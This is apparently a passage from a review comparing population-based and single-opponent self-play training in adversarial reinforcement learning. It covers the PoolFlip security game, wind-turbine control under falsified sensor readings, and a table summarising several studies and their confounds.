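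In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) study a security game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a server. Neither player sees when the other takes it. On each of 100 turns, a player can do nothing, spend 1 point to check who holds the resource, or spend 2 points to take it, and the holder earns 1 point per turn. The two roles here differ only in that the defender holds the resource at the start.

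Cadet and colleagues trained defenders against five scripted attackers, including one that strikes every four turns and one that checks regularly and strikes back if it has lost control. They compared two main approaches. Iterated best response trains the defender against one attacker after another. Their method, Flip-PSRO, draws attackers from the whole pool throughout training, either uniformly or with more weight on attackers that keep the defender from holding the resource for a target share of the game. They tested the defenders on seven new versions of the training attackers with different timing.

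| Defender | Average reward, training attackers | Lowest | Average reward, new attackers | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker at a time | 23.2 | 9.2 | 14.2 | −19.0 |
| Pool, uniform | 25.8 | 9.3 | 27.2 | −11.0 |
| Pool, 50% ownership target | 31.1 | 16.4 | 32.3 | 4.2 |
| Pool, 70% ownership target | 27.4 | 9.3 | 20.1 | −12.4 |

The pool's advantage is much clearer against new attackers than against familiar ones. It also depends on the weighting, since the average reward against new attackers ranges from 20.1 to 32.3 for different pools. Reporting only the result for the best weighting overstates the benefit of the pool itself.

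Training the defender against one attacker at a time led to forgetting. The defender earned 23.5 against the last attacker in its sequence, almost the same as the 23.7 earned by a specialist trained only against that attacker. Against the second attacker, it earned 9.2, while a specialist trained only against that one earned 42.0.

However, iterated best response in this experiment differs somewhat from the single-model scheme because the scripted attackers never learn. The experiment therefore tests whether a defender should train against a fixed set of opponents together or in turn, not whether two learners that keep adapting to each other will cycle. The game also isn't zero-sum, because both players' payoffs include a penalty for their own actions, so the guarantee that an equilibrium policy has in a zero-sum game doesn't apply.

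Cadet and colleagues also added the defender's own past versions to the pool, in a variant where checking carried a penalty of 0.1. This lowered the defender's rewards against the scripted attackers. The trained policies had found one obvious strategy, checking often and striking back, and games between them ended in stalemate. A checkpoint pool adds little when all the checkpoints play alike, and it leaves fewer games against opponents that play differently. Nobody trained a new attacker against the finished defenders, so their exploitability is unknown.

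In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026), two learners adapt to each other. A controller turns two wind turbines slightly away from the wind so that the front one's wake disturbs the rear one less. An adversary sees the true sensor readings and falsifies them within limits, such as 10 degrees for wind direction. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's, so this is a zero-sum game, though the two players have very different roles.

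Quick and colleagues trained both sides with PPO in three ways:

- In the arms race, each new controller trains only against the latest adversary, and the next adversary then trains against that controller.
- In the pool version, each new controller trains against all earlier adversaries and random sensor noise, chosen uniformly at the start of each episode.
- In concurrent self-play, both sides learn at the same time.

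The arms race and concurrent self-play are single-model schemes, since each side meets only the other side's latest policy. Each round lasted 250,000 steps.

The arms race produced the most robust controller. Quick and colleagues took the best controller and the strongest adversary from each method, added a controller trained only on random noise, and tested all of them under five wind conditions. In its worst match-up, the arms-race controller still produced 7.9 per cent more power than turbines that simply face the wind. Other controllers lost 32 and 39 per cent in theirs. The controller trained on random noise had the 39 per cent loss, because the adversary caused it to turn the turbines to extreme angles.

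This result contradicts the usual argument for a pool, but it is weak evidence. The arms race cycled much as theory predicts. One of its controllers had lost the ability to cope with random noise, and another had lost the ability to run the turbines with accurate sensors. Quick and colleagues chose the winning controller, from the seventh round, because it had the best average against the adversaries from its own method. A different stopping point could have produced a poor controller. The pool controllers did best with accurate sensors and under random noise in nearly every round, so they might have been the better choice if ordinary operation mattered most.

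Quick and colleagues warn that the results vary so much between random seeds that other seeds would almost certainly change them. The set-ups also differed, since the arms race and the pool collected experience from six simulations in parallel, while concurrent self-play used one simulation and larger batches. None of the three methods had clearly converged to an equilibrium, and in concurrent self-play the adversary came to dominate the controller. The final comparison used the strongest adversary from each method instead of training a new one against each finalist, so the 7.9 per cent is not a true worst case.

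### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Game | Budget | Measure | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | Five two-player games, four of them similar | 7,000 runs of 10 million steps | Exact exploitability, and matches | Tuned policy gradients matched or beat NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD | NFSP and PSRO also used a different learner, and only their original versions took part |
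| McDonald and colleagues | Fighting game | 25 million steps, five seeds | Matches, and trained attackers | The checkpoint pool won its matches but was not significantly harder to exploit than PPO | Light tuning and few seeds |
| *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* | Four-player card game | 320,000 games, one seed | Win rate against three simple programs | The current model was a better opponent than old checkpoints, by 1.4 to 3.2 points for PPO | One seed, and four players |
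| Straka and Schmid | Generals.io | 36 hours on one graphics processor | Matches between versions | Adding a pool of three won 70.2% against the version without it | The pool came last, possibly with extra training time |
| Straka and colleagues | Generals.io | Seven days on four graphics processors | Public ladder and matches | A single model became superhuman and beat the 2025 agent 22–1 | Simulator, network, rewards and amount of data all changed too |
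| Cadet and colleagues | Security game | 200 rounds of 100 games | Reward against scripted attackers | The best pool earned 32.3 against new attackers, and training on one attacker at a time earned 14.2 | Opponents never learn, and the game is not zero-sum |
| Quick and colleagues | Wind-farm control | 250,000 steps per round | Power under attack by selected adversaries | Training against the latest adversary gave the best worst case, a 7.9% gain | Large variation between seeds, and different simulation set-ups |
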